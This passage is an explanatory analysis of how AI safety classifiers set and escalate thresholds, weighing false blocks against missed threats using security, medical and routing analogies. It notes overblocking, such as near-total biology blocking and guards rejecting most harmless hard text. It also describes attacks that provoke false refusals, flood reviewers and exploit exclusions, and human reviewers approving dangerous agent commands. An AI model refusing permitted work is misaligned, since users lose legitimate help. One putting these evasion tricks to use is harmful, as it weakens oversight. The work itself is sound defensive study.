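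These results depend on how much harm a suspension prevents. If it also stopped 10,000 units of harm from the attacker's later messages, suspending would become better than blocking at 4% instead of 32%. A designer will suspend too few people if the calculation omits future harm, and too many if it assumes that every flagged user is a persistent attacker.

### What a lowered threshold costs

Lowering the threshold for a user's later messages is also an action and belongs on the same ladder. Suppose an alarm lowers the downstream threshold from 3.09 to 2.32 for the user's next 50 items, and the service blocks whatever it flags. If one in ten of a real attacker's later items is also a threat, the attacker would send five more threats. The lower threshold would catch about 1.4 more of them than the usual one, preventing about 13,000 units of harm.

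An innocent user would face about 0.46 extra false blocks. Each of these would trigger another 50 items at the lower threshold, bringing the expected total to about 0.85 false blocks, at a cost of 17 units. If the user has a 0.89% chance of being an attacker, the net value of escalation is about +99 units. It stays positive as long as that chance is above about 0.13%.

At a threshold of 1.59, by contrast, the reproduction number would be above 1, so the cost to an innocent user would grow without limit unless something else ended the escalated state. A designer who counted only the first 50 items would miss this.

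### Reviewers, delays and repeated harm

Human reviewers can tell threats from harmless items better than most classifiers can, but their time is scarce, so a designer can treat it as a budget with a price. If we assume for simplicity that reviews are immediate and always correct, the service suspends every attacker it reviews and leaves everyone else alone. The value of a review is then how much it improves on the best automatic action.

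| Probability of a threat | Best automatic action | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Do nothing | 5 |
| 0.89% | Block | 29 |
| 10% | Block | 118 |
| 32% | Block | 334 |
| 90% | Suspend | 50 |
| 99% | Suspend | 5 |

Reviews are most valuable when a block and a suspension are almost equally good choices. Many teams would review the most suspicious items first, but that wastes time on accounts the service was right to suspend anyway.

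If reviewers can handle 100 of the day's flagged items, they should take those with a probability between 13% and 70%. The least valuable of these reviews is worth 150 units, so a reviewer should be moved to other work only if the expected benefit is at least that much for each review given up. With only 50 reviews a day, this minimum value would rise to about 230 units and the range would narrow to between 21% and 54%. Lee, Fan and colleagues (2000) warn in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* that when a team has no such rule, a flood of alarms can force it to raise its thresholds in a hurry and miss real attacks.

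Poor calibration leads to unnecessary reviews. In one test in *UniGuard* (2026), a guard model declined to classify cases when its confidence was too low. Without a calibration step, it was accurate on the cases it kept but kept far fewer. With good calibration, selective review can greatly reduce errors. When Na's model declined to classify the half of cases it was least sure about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

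Delay also counts against escalation. The reasoning guard that Na tested took about ten seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for the score-only guard. Each day, running the reasoning guard on all of the example service's million items would add a combined 117 days of waiting, while running it only on the flagged items would add about 28 hours. A check as good as the downstream classifier is worth about 19 units per flagged item, so the wait is justified unless users mind it almost as much as a false block.

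Delay also gives an attack time to succeed. Lee and colleagues account for this by counting the share of the damage that occurs before the response as part of the cost of a correct alarm. If half the harm in the example service happened while a request waited for review, even a perfect review would be worth only 45 units for a typical flagged item. An immediate block is worth 60, so in that case the service should block first and review later.

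A simple total of costs also ignores who bears them. Ten false blocks cost 200 units whether they affect ten people once each or one chemistry teacher ten times. If repeated blocks are worse for the teacher, the cost can rise with each one. Suppose the first false block in a month costs 20 units, the second 40, the third 60 and so on. Ten in a month then cost one person 1,100 units. From the third block onward, slowing a typical flagged request is better than blocking it. Only blocks that a reviewer has found to be false should count toward the increase, because otherwise persistent attackers would get more lenient treatment.

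The cost of an action also depends on how long it lasts. The National Research Council cites a commission's finding that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in "practical suspension", sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale. If a week's suspension costs 500 units and the cost grows in proportion to its length, a year's suspension costs 26,000. Suspension would then be better than a block only above a probability of about 96%.

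### Cost models from computer security

Intrusion detection researchers worked out many of these ideas around 2000. Lee and colleagues divided the costs into damage, response and the computing needed to run the detector. They scored an attack that gains full control of a machine at 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for the response. Scanning a network for weaknesses scored 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for the response, so responding would cost more than the damage, and it was better just to log the scan. They also multiplied damage by the importance of the target, so an attack that makes a service unavailable scored 150 against a firewall but 60 against a Unix workstation.

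One test of the approach used simulated traffic from a military network. Missing every attack would have cost 38,256 units, and perfect detection would still have cost 24,046 because each response has a cost. Responding to every predicted attack cost between 27,105 and 28,255, depending on the model. Responding only when the damage would exceed the cost of the response reduced this to between 24,646 and 25,776. The model with the lowest cost was not the most accurate, though the difference was small. Running checks that need little computation first, and more demanding ones only when necessary, cut computing costs by 57% to 79%.

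Their decision rule compares damage with response costs as if the alarm were correct. That did little harm in a test where the models made errors on less than 0.2% of connections. The rule would fail in the example service, where 99% of upstream alarms are false. If a response costs 40 units whether or not the attack is real, and the attack would do 100 units of damage, the response is worthwhile only if the probability of a real attack is above 40%.

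*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses the base rate of attacks and the relative cost of a miss to calculate the expected cost of each point on a detector's ROC curve, then chooses the point with the lowest expected cost. In the same simulated traffic, 43 of 660,000 sessions were attacks. When a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best setting for one detector caught 72% of attacks and flagged 0.015% of harmless sessions. Its expected cost per session was 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with 0.033 times with no detector.

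They then tuned two detectors together, as an airport might tune an X-ray machine and an explosives detector. Two independent detectors of this quality reduced the expected cost to less than 0.003. When attacks were extremely rare, the best rule was to respond only if both detectors raised an alarm. When attacks were more common, it was best to respond if either did. Adding a second detector helped even when it was worse than the first at every setting. The calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

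Ulvila and Gaffney also explain where the cost figures can come from. The cost of a false alarm includes the responder's time and the disruption to users during the investigation. The cost of a miss includes the damage before anyone notices and the work to restore the system. Industry surveys can provide a starting value, but Ulvila and Gaffney consider an organization's own records a better basis.

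### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when a test suggests that a patient may need a biopsy. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to show whether a test improves such choices. The method uses a quantity called net benefit, whose formula *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces back to Peirce in 1884:

*net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × odds at the threshold*

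A doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer is using a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Vickers and colleagues explain that these odds imply the doctor in effect considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Patients and doctors differ on this, so the method plots net benefit over a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. A test is worth using if it has the highest net benefit across all reasonable preferences.

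The next table does the same for the example service. Net benefit is given in threats caught per day, after subtracting false positives at the exchange rate at the top of each column.

| Policy | 5 false alarms per miss | 85 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 3.09 | −154 | 35 | 45 | 46 |
| 1.59 after an alarm, otherwise 3.09 | −223 | 69 | 86 | 88 |
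| 1.59 after an alarm, 3.85 after silence | −39 | 78 | 84 | 85 |
| Flag everything | −199,880 | −11,664 | −900 | 90 |

The fixed threshold is never best. Raising the threshold after silence is best for exchange rates between about 7 and 350, and keeping it at 3.09 is best from about 350 to 80,000. An operator choosing between these policies only needs to know which range the real exchange rate falls in.

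*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) provides a quick check. Acting on a set of alarms is better than doing nothing only if their precision is above the action's break-even probability. In the example service, upstream alarms have a precision of 0.89%, which is high enough for a block (break-even 0.22%) but not for a suspension (break-even 4.8%).

Net benefit also measures how much calibration helps. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study of brain scans, recalibrating a model raised its net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at the same threshold.

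### When a miss could be catastrophic

A problem with all these methods is that enormous possible harm can justify acting without any alarm. If a threat in the example service did 375,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, an average item's 1-in-10,000 chance of being a threat would be enough to justify blocking it. At 3.7 million, the service should block even items that the upstream classifier has passed, unless the downstream classifier clears them. At 48 million, the best policy without any classifier would be to suspend every user. The same problem occurs in Ulvila and Gaffney's model at a much lower cost ratio. When a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, responding to every session is best once more than 0.71% of sessions are attacks.

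Anthropic's near-total block on biology queries at Fable 5's launch followed this logic, at least in part. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a "pessimistic threshold" set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. In the example service, a downstream threshold based on 100 known threats would typically be about 0.5 and flag 31% of harmless items. With 1,000 known threats, it would be about −0.2 and flag 60%. Collecting more examples makes this rule harsher but still doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the next threat.

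Critics object that the costs are invented. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, states that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold is not connected to real harms. Lee and colleagues, who built a cost model, report that trying to quantify everything usually gives misleading results, and that using rough relative sizes of the costs is safer.

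The National Research Council advised against using quantitative cost-benefit analysis to decide on polygraph screening. It thought the evidence for many of the inputs was too weak, and it saw no scientific way to weigh laboratory morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It thought scientists should describe the likely results of each option and leave the value judgments to elected officials or their appointees.

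The objection is strongest for catastrophes, because the harm figure then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. A harm of 10,000 units might stand for a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would do 10 billion units of harm. If the chance were one in 10,000, the figure would be a million, and the service should block everyone. The figure should include only the harm that the action prevents. If an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere, a block would prevent very little harm, even if the attack were terrible.

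False positives can also do great harm. The National Research Council pointed out that losing essential staff to false accusations could damage national security. A biology safeguard that stops vaccine researchers raises the same problem. A designer who counts unlikely disasters from missed threats also has to look for those that false positives could cause.

One way to avoid putting a number on the harm of a catastrophe is to fix a false positive budget, such as 0.1% of harmless items, and catch as many threats as possible within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that ranking items by their likelihood ratio achieves this. A budget is easy to explain and monitor, and it keeps the rule from eventually flagging everyone. But it still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the example service's base rate, a budget of 0.1% for the downstream classifier alone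 implies that a miss is 85 times as bad. If threats became ten times rarer and the budget stayed the same, the implied ratio would rise to about 850 without anyone having decided that misses were now worse.

Designers can also use a range of costs. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. The 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the 30% threshold treats it as 2.3 times as bad. In the example service, blocking is the best response to an upstream alarm for any harm between about 4,200 and 530,000 units, so people whose estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 100 can still agree to block.

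Finally, an operator can start with a threshold already in use and work out how many false alarms it accepts for each additional threat it catches. Reviewers label a sample of items that only just passed the threshold. If three of 1,000 are threats, the ratio is about 330 to one, and the people responsible can say whether they would defend that. Three threats is a small sample, so the true figure could be from about 110 to 1,600, but even with a rough estimate, the operator may find that two teams at the same company are using ratios that differ by a factor of a hundred.

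Invented numbers are less of a problem for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. For spam or fraud, operators can estimate costs from experience, and the best action often stays the same over a wide range of estimates. For a catastrophe, the calculation can show which assumptions would justify blocking everyone, but not whether they are true. A fixed budget with a named person responsible for it is easier to defend than a threshold that depends on a probability no one can measure.

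### Writing the rule down

A designer can put a complete rule on one page. This is a possible entry for blocking in the example service.

| Part of the rule | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Block one request. The account stays open and the user can appeal. |
| Trigger | Calibrated probability of a threat between 0.37% and 32% |
| Harm | 10,000 units, with a plausible range of 5,000 to 100,000 |
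| Effect | Prevents 90% of the harm, according to tests with simulated attacks |
| Cost to an innocent user | 20 units, rising by 20 for each earlier block that month that a reviewer found to be false |
| Limits | At most 0.2% of harmless requests blocked, and 100 reviews a day |
| Owner | The head of user safety, who approves any change to the costs or limits |
| Evidence | Last month's calibration check on labeled traffic, including the number of real threats in it |
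| Review date | In three months, or sooner if the base rate, a classifier or the usage policy changes |

The owner should be someone who answers for both misses and false alarms. A security team that hears only about attacks will tend to set the cost of a miss too high, and a sales team that hears only from angry customers will tend to set it too low. The review date matters because the costs change. Lee and colleagues advise repeating the analysis periodically as an organization's assets and policies change. They also keep the costs in a separate module from the detector, so a cost can be changed without retraining the detector.

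## What happens when alarms are provoked or ignored?

The calculations so far assume that false alarms are accidents and that someone acts on the true ones. But if an alarm can get a user blocked, someone can deliberately set one off to harm that user. People who receive too many false alarms also tend to stop reading them, or to change the rules so that the alarms no longer go off.

### Setting off someone else's alarm

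Most research on attacking AI safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which cause misses. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied attackers who want a safeguard to reject another person's harmless requests. In one scenario, the attacker tampered with the template that the victim's software adds to every request. A short, innocent-looking addition made Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, reject more than 97% of requests. In another, the attacker corrupted the data used to fine-tune a ChatGPT model, which then refused 78% of requests. Both attacks require access to the victim's software or the model's training, which most attackers don't have.

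Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, showed that an attacker may not need to touch the victim's software to provoke alarms. They altered ordinary pictures in ways that people can't see. An attacker could post such pictures online for others to use. Four open guard models rejected 78% to 84% of the requests that included an altered picture, although the researchers prepared the pictures without knowing what users would ask. The attacker does need a full copy of the guard model, which is easy to get for an open model but not for a company's private one.

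The attack could also steer the guard model toward flagging a particular type of violation, such as violence or sexual content. The type matters under escalation because services punish some violations more severely than others. Shi and colleagues warn that a service might escalate enforcement after the false alarms, though they measured only the rejections.

In their tests, the guards flagged at most 0.4% of unaltered pictures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this figure is low because the test discarded pictures and prompts that caused false alarms before the attack. The figure therefore doesn't show that guard models rarely block harmless requests. One guard in the later paper blocked 76% to 81% of harmless text chosen to be difficult. An attacker might find enough harmless material of this kind without altering anything.

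Provoking an alarm can stop an inspection instead of blocking a user. Anthropic once documented a phrase that made Claude refuse, to let developers test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that attackers could use the phrase to deny service, and that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that opens with text apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse before it reaches the malicious code, though conventional scanning methods still work.

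An attacker can also exhaust the safeguard's computing power. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies attacks that make an AI agent's guardrail reason for as long as possible. These attacks don't require a false alarm, but an attacker has an extra reason to cause one if the chain sends flagged items to a slower stage.

### How much harm one provoked alarm can do

The harm depends mainly on how many later items the alarm affects. The next table uses the earlier examples and assumes the victim sends only harmless requests.

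| What an alarm does | Provoked alarms needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks one request | 1 | One lost request |
| Moves a 20-message conversation to a weaker model | 1 | About ten messages answered by the weaker model |
| Lowers the threshold to 2.32 for the next 50 items | 1 | 0.85 extra false blocks on average |
| Lowers the threshold until the account has 1,000 clean checks in a row | 1 every ten days, at 100 checks a day | The account never leaves the escalated state |
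| Suspends a company for a week after 25 alarms in one day | 25 | 70,000 lost requests |

A rule that requires a clean record is especially easy to exploit. An attacker only has to provoke an alarm before each clean run is complete, so about 37 provoked alarms a year would keep an innocent account escalated permanently, even if the classifier made no other mistakes. Anthropic's enhanced safety filters could be vulnerable in the same way if provoked alarms counted as violations.

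The last row uses the earlier example of a company with 100 users who each send 100 requests a day. Ordinary false alarms would reach the daily limit of 25 only about once in 58 years, but one customer or employee could reach it in minutes by sending 25 obviously forbidden requests.

Provoked alarms also make genuine ones less informative. If attackers caused 10,000 extra upstream alarms a day in the example service, the upstream false positive rate would double to 2% and the likelihood ratio of an alarm would fall from 90 to 45. The best downstream threshold after an alarm would rise from 1.59 to 1.82. If the operator knew that a particular alarm came from a planted picture, that alarm would be no evidence about the user and shouldn't change the threshold for the user's later items.

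Attackers can also flood human reviewers with harmless items, which could hide a real attack. In the earlier example, reviewers could handle 100 of the day's flagged items, and each review was worth at least 150 units. Suppose an attacker adds 300 harmless items that look equally suspicious. Reviewers who can't tell them apart will reach only about 25 of the original 100, and the service will lose at least 11,000 units of value a day.

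An operator can reduce these risks by recording where the flagged material came from. If the same picture sets off alarms in 500 accounts, the service can investigate that one picture and has little reason to suspect the account holders.

### Charging for refusals

Attackers can also abuse a safeguard by probing it repeatedly, sending thousands of variations of a forbidden request until one gets through. If refusals are free, the failed attempts cost almost nothing. To disrupt such attacks, Anthropic charges for some refusals, but only in the three categories with its lowest false positive rates: biology, advanced AI development and the extraction of Claude's private reasoning.

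The charge makes large attacks more expensive but won't stop a rich attacker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the latest version of Constitutional Classifiers++. At a hypothetical one cent per attempt, the search would cost about $2,000.

One objection to charging for refusals is that innocent users pay when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that beneficial life sciences and benign machine learning work can trigger refusal categories that Anthropic charges for. If a weaker model then answers, the user pays for that request as well as for the refusal. Refused requests also count toward the customer's request limit.

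A low false positive rate doesn't settle the objection, because most charges could still fall on innocent users. If a classifier in the example service caught 90% of threats and flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would stop 90 threats and about 1,000 harmless requests a day, so more than nine in ten charges would be mistakes. But during a coordinated attack with 100,000 hostile requests, about 99% of charges would fall on attackers. The policy's fairness therefore depends on how much of the refused traffic is hostile, which Anthropic hasn't published.

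The average charge per harmless user would be small, but some users would pay far more than others. The biologist in the earlier look-alike example, whose messages each classifier flagged 8% of the time, would pay for a refusal about once every 12 requests.

According to Anthropic, alarms about private reasoning usually come from prompts that ask Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer, for example in a "scratchpad" section. A developer might include such an instruction in a template without intending to copy the model. The alarm may be correct under Anthropic's policy, and therefore not a false positive, but the developer would keep getting refusals until someone found the instruction.

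Charging also doesn't deter an attacker who provokes alarms in someone else's account, because the victim gets the bill. For developers who use automatic fallback, Anthropic sends requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour after a conversation falls back, but only requests in that conversation. This saves the developer from paying for repeated, predictable refusals, but it also prolongs the effect of a single false alarm.

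### Exclusions accumulate

False alarms can also make a system less sensitive. When a security rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst often adds an exclusion so that the rule skips a particular program, account or folder. This is the reverse of threshold escalation, because earlier alarms lead to fewer later ones.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured how exclusions build up in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Many organizations and security products use these rules. The collection keeps every past version, so the study could cover 8,234 revisions to the logic of 2,355 rules from December 2016 to April 2026.

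Few of these revisions were labeled as adding an exclusion, so the study used a program to compare each version of a rule with the next. If the rule didn't start looking for anything new, the program counted the revision as a narrowing when the list of exclusions grew and as a relaxation when it shrank.

The program found 1,642 changes that narrowed a rule and 304 that relaxed one, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and only 37 wider. The average rule had fewer than 0.1 net added exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026, so the total didn't grow just because the collection got larger.

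The study estimates that 90% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 87% after three. About half of the removals happened within six months, and removals almost stopped after two years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique, where a blind spot matters most.

One rule detects programs that load a Windows component used to manage backup copies of files. Backup software loads this component legitimately, but ransomware also loads it before encrypting a victim's files. The rule gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain and three were rewritten in a slightly different form. Two of the remaining exclusions cover everything in the standard folders for installed programs. According to a comment, users should replace these two with the specific programs they run, but the public rule has included the broad version for three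 and a half years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because analysts usually review a rule in response to an alarm, and an exclusion prevents those alarms. The timing of the removals fits this explanation, though the study didn't test it directly.

The counts are approximate. One researcher checked a sample of 120 revisions by hand and couldn't classify 27 of them. Among the narrowings that could be classified, the program was right 83% of the time. It also missed some narrowings, such as revisions that replaced several specific exclusions with one broader one. The study's test for removals could only overstate how often people removed exclusions, so the true survival rate may be higher.

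A more important limit is that the study examined a public collection, not a working security system, and organizations may add or remove exclusions of their own. The study also can't show whether any particular exclusion was a mistake, and many were probably sensible. It found no evidence that attackers had used these gaps, although about 64% of exclusions based on file paths would apply to any program with the right name, even one run by an attacker with no special privileges.

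### How noise at one stage causes blindness at another

An exclusion can affect organizations that never had the false alarms it was meant to stop. If one company's backup software sets off a SigmaHQ rule, a maintainer may exclude that software from the public version of the rule. Every organization that downloads the update then gets the same blind spot, even if it has never used the software.

The same can happen within a chain. Suppose upstream alarms make a downstream classifier more sensitive, and the extra false positives overwhelm the team that handles its alarms. The team may add an exclusion downstream, even though the upstream alarms caused the problem. Unless the exclusion applies only to escalated items, it will also hide threats that the downstream classifier would have caught at its usual threshold.

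In the example service, the best policy produces 617 false positives and 84.8 catches a day. Suppose an exclusion would remove 60% of the false positives but also 2% of the catches. It would prevent about 370 false positives a day, while the lost catches would be as bad as about 144 false positives, at the usual 85 false alarms per miss. The exclusion would therefore be worth adding, unless it removed more than about 5% of the catches.

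If attackers discovered the exclusion and changed their methods until it hid 30% of the catches, the service would lose about 2,160 units a day to save the same 370. The alarm log would not reveal the change, because it would show only fewer alarms, which is what the team wanted when it added the exclusion.

Users of AI agents create similar blind spots to avoid interruptions. When Claude Code runs in manual mode, it asks for permission before many actions, and users can write rules that approve some commands in advance. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Most of these users had approved either every shell command or a programming language that can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

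Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it runs, because they would let commands bypass its classifier, but it still applies more specific approvals. People who were most tired of approving prompts therefore get some protection back without finding and deleting their old rules.

### People who approve almost everything

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alarms after receiving many that didn't matter. A study Anthropic published in August 2026 tested it in people who approve an AI agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running anything dangerous.

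The testers rejected 143 of the planted commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, so readers can calculate how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
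| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a person added even less than the 13.6% detection rate suggests.

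The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Becoming less suspicious after 50 harmless prompts in a row is partly reasonable, because the next one is probably harmless too, but it leaves little protection against the rare dangerous command.

These results call for some caution. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. People who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw the dangerous command earlier, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

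Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 3%. If nearly all the prompts are harmless, and people reject dangerous commands as often as the testers did (13.6%), a human rejection has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.5 (13.6% divided by 3%). In Anthropic's earlier tests, a block by auto mode's full chain had a ratio of about 208. The comparison is rough because it mixes different groups of actions, and because people may reject a command for reasons unrelated to safety.

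### Relying on a person to absorb false positives

Human review, which designers often cite to justify a lenient threshold, works only if the reviewer keeps catching threats after seeing many false alarms. In the example service, suppose a reviewer sees all 702 of the day's alarms under the best policy and clears every false one. The service would save 617 units, but each true alarm the reviewer dismissed would cost 85. To improve on automatic action, the reviewer would have to uphold at least 91% of the true alarms, even if review time were free.

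A reviewer who upheld only 13.6% would stop only about 12 of the day's 100 threats. The total cost would be about 7,500 units, compared with 1,910 for automatic action and 8,500 for doing nothing. Trained reviewers should do much better than the testers in Anthropic's study, particularly since about one in eight of these alarms is real. But a designer has to measure their performance on a queue as long as the one they will face.

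The length of that queue is another reason to raise the downstream threshold when there is no upstream alarm. A fixed threshold gives reviewers about 1,050 alarms a day. Lowering the threshold after upstream alarms increases this to about 1,640, but if the operator also raises the threshold when there is no upstream alarm, the total falls to about 700. An operator who only lowers the threshold may lose the extra catches because inattentive reviewers miss them.

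People may also do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about the quality of the plan, but they show that users don't approve everything by reflex. Auto mode now asks for manual approval only after repeated blocks, so its users should see far fewer prompts than the testers did, and each comes with a reason for concern. Anthropic's study didn't test how well people judge such prompts.

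## How should an escalation end, and how can it be tested?

A false or provoked alarm does limited harm if the escalation it starts ends soon. Suppose one alarm from the example service's downstream classifier lowers a user's threshold from 3.09 to 2.32. This raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% and the detection rate from 46% to 75%. The table compares rules for ending the escalation. The attacker in the last column is persistent, and one in ten of their messages is a threat.

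| When the threshold returns to normal | Harmless user's checks at the lower threshold | Harmless user's false positive rate | Attacker's threats caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0% | 0.10% | 46% |
| After 1,000 clean checks in a row | 99.96% | 1.0% | 75% |
| After 100 clean checks in a row | 15% | 0.23% | 75% |
| After 100 checks, whatever happens | 9% | 0.18% | 70% |
| After 100 checks in a row with no score above 3.09 | 10% | 0.19% | 75% |

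### Expiry and renewal

If escalation ends after a fixed 100 checks, a harmless user who sends 100 messages a day returns to the normal threshold in one day. Waiting for 1,000 clean checks in a row would take decades. However, the fixed expiry also returns the attacker to the normal threshold, where they send about 21 messages before setting off another alarm. This lowers the share of threats caught from 75% to 70%.

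Under the fixed expiry, alarms during the escalation can't prolong it. The last rule in the table lets an alarm renew the escalation, but only if the score would have raised an alarm at the usual threshold. A harmless user has about a 10% chance of such an alarm in 100 checks, compared with 63% for an alarm at the lowered threshold. The persistent attacker has a 99% chance, so ignoring weaker alarms when deciding whether to renew barely reduces detection.

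A short escalation works less well against occasional attackers. If only one message in 100 is a threat, the last rule catches 59% of threats, while the requirement of 1,000 clean checks catches 75%. Extending the last rule to 1,000 checks would also catch 75%, but 63% of a harmless user's checks would use the lower threshold. Attackers can also wait out a time limit, or use up a fixed number of checks by sending harmless messages.

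Anthropic removes its enhanced safety filters after a period of "no or few violations", and allowing a few rather than none could make a large difference. At a 1% false positive rate, a harmless user has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks with no false alarms, but a 92% chance of having no more than two. The persistent attacker has less than a 1% chance of staying within that limit.

### Gradual decay

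Since the 1990s, internet routers have used an escalation rule with gradual decay, called route flap damping. Routers exchange information about which routes lead to which blocks of addresses, and a route that repeatedly disappears and returns, or "flaps", floods them with updates. With damping, a router adds 1,000 penalty points each time a neighbor withdraws the route, and the penalty halves every 15 minutes. By default, Cisco's routers suspend a route when its penalty exceeds 2,000 points and restore it when the penalty falls below 750 (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014, *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*).

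Three withdrawals in quick succession would therefore suspend a route for about 30 minutes. RIPE, a forum for network operators, explained in its 2001 recommendations that flaps during the suspension add more points. Because the total penalty is capped, a route returns within an hour of its last flap, but one that keeps flapping can stay suspended indefinitely.

The rule still suspended too many stable routes. When a route fails, routers may announce several alternatives before they settle, so one failure can look like repeated flapping. Well-connected sites were affected most because they had more alternatives. In 2006, RIPE advised operators to turn the rule off because it did more harm than good. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) recommended using it again, with a suspension threshold of at least 6,000 points. The figures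 below come from a week of measurements in 2010.

| Suspension threshold | Routes suspended | Reduction in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 points | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 points | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 points | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20,000 points | 0.08% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 90% of the suspended routes and kept 40% of the benefit. This was possible because 3% of routes produced 36% of the updates. Raising a safeguard's threshold would have a similar result only if a small number of accounts sent most of the threats.

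A classifier's threshold should return to its normal level as the evidence behind the alarm becomes less relevant. Suppose an alarm makes a user's next message ten times as likely as average to be a threat, and this excess risk halves every 50 messages. After 150 messages, the user's messages are about twice as likely as average to be threats. By then the threshold should have risen from 2.32 to 2.84, where the false positive rate is 0.23% and the classifier would catch 56% of threats instead of 75%. An operator can choose the rate of decay by measuring how soon confirmed attackers send another threat.

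### Scope and caps

Applying an escalation narrowly limits how many harmless messages a false alarm can affect. Suppose a company has 100 users who each send 100 messages a day, and an alarm lowers the threshold to 2.32 for 24 hours. The change adds about 0.9 false alarms on average if it applies only to the user who set off the alarm, and about 90 if it applies to the whole company.

However, an attacker can move to another account. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Its safety identifiers don't carry over automatically from one API to another, so a developer has to send the same identifier through each. A service can also narrow an escalation's scope by subject. For example, an alarm about a chemical weapon might lower the threshold for chemistry but not for hacking.

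A cap on the shift keeps repeated alarms from lowering the threshold indefinitely. In the earlier example, where each alarm lowered the threshold by 0.77, a cap that stopped it at 2.32 would keep the false positive rate at 1% after a second alarm, even if someone provoked the alarms deliberately. But the service would catch 75% of a persistent attacker's threats instead of 93%. The rule could allow a lower threshold once a reviewer has confirmed a threat, since a confirmation is much stronger evidence than another automatic alarm.

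### Denials, appeals and irreversible steps

Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude try another approach after a block, and hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, if half of all false blocks were immediately followed by another, a run of three would occur about once in 2,000 checks. Reaching 20 false blocks in total would take about 5,000 checks, so most harmless sessions would reach the limit of three first.

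When the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The total count doesn't decay and resets only when it reaches 20, so the limit treats 20 blocks in an hour the same as 20 spread across 5,000 actions. Counting only blocks within the last 1,000 checks would distinguish these cases, though an agent could then avoid the limit by spreading out its attempts.

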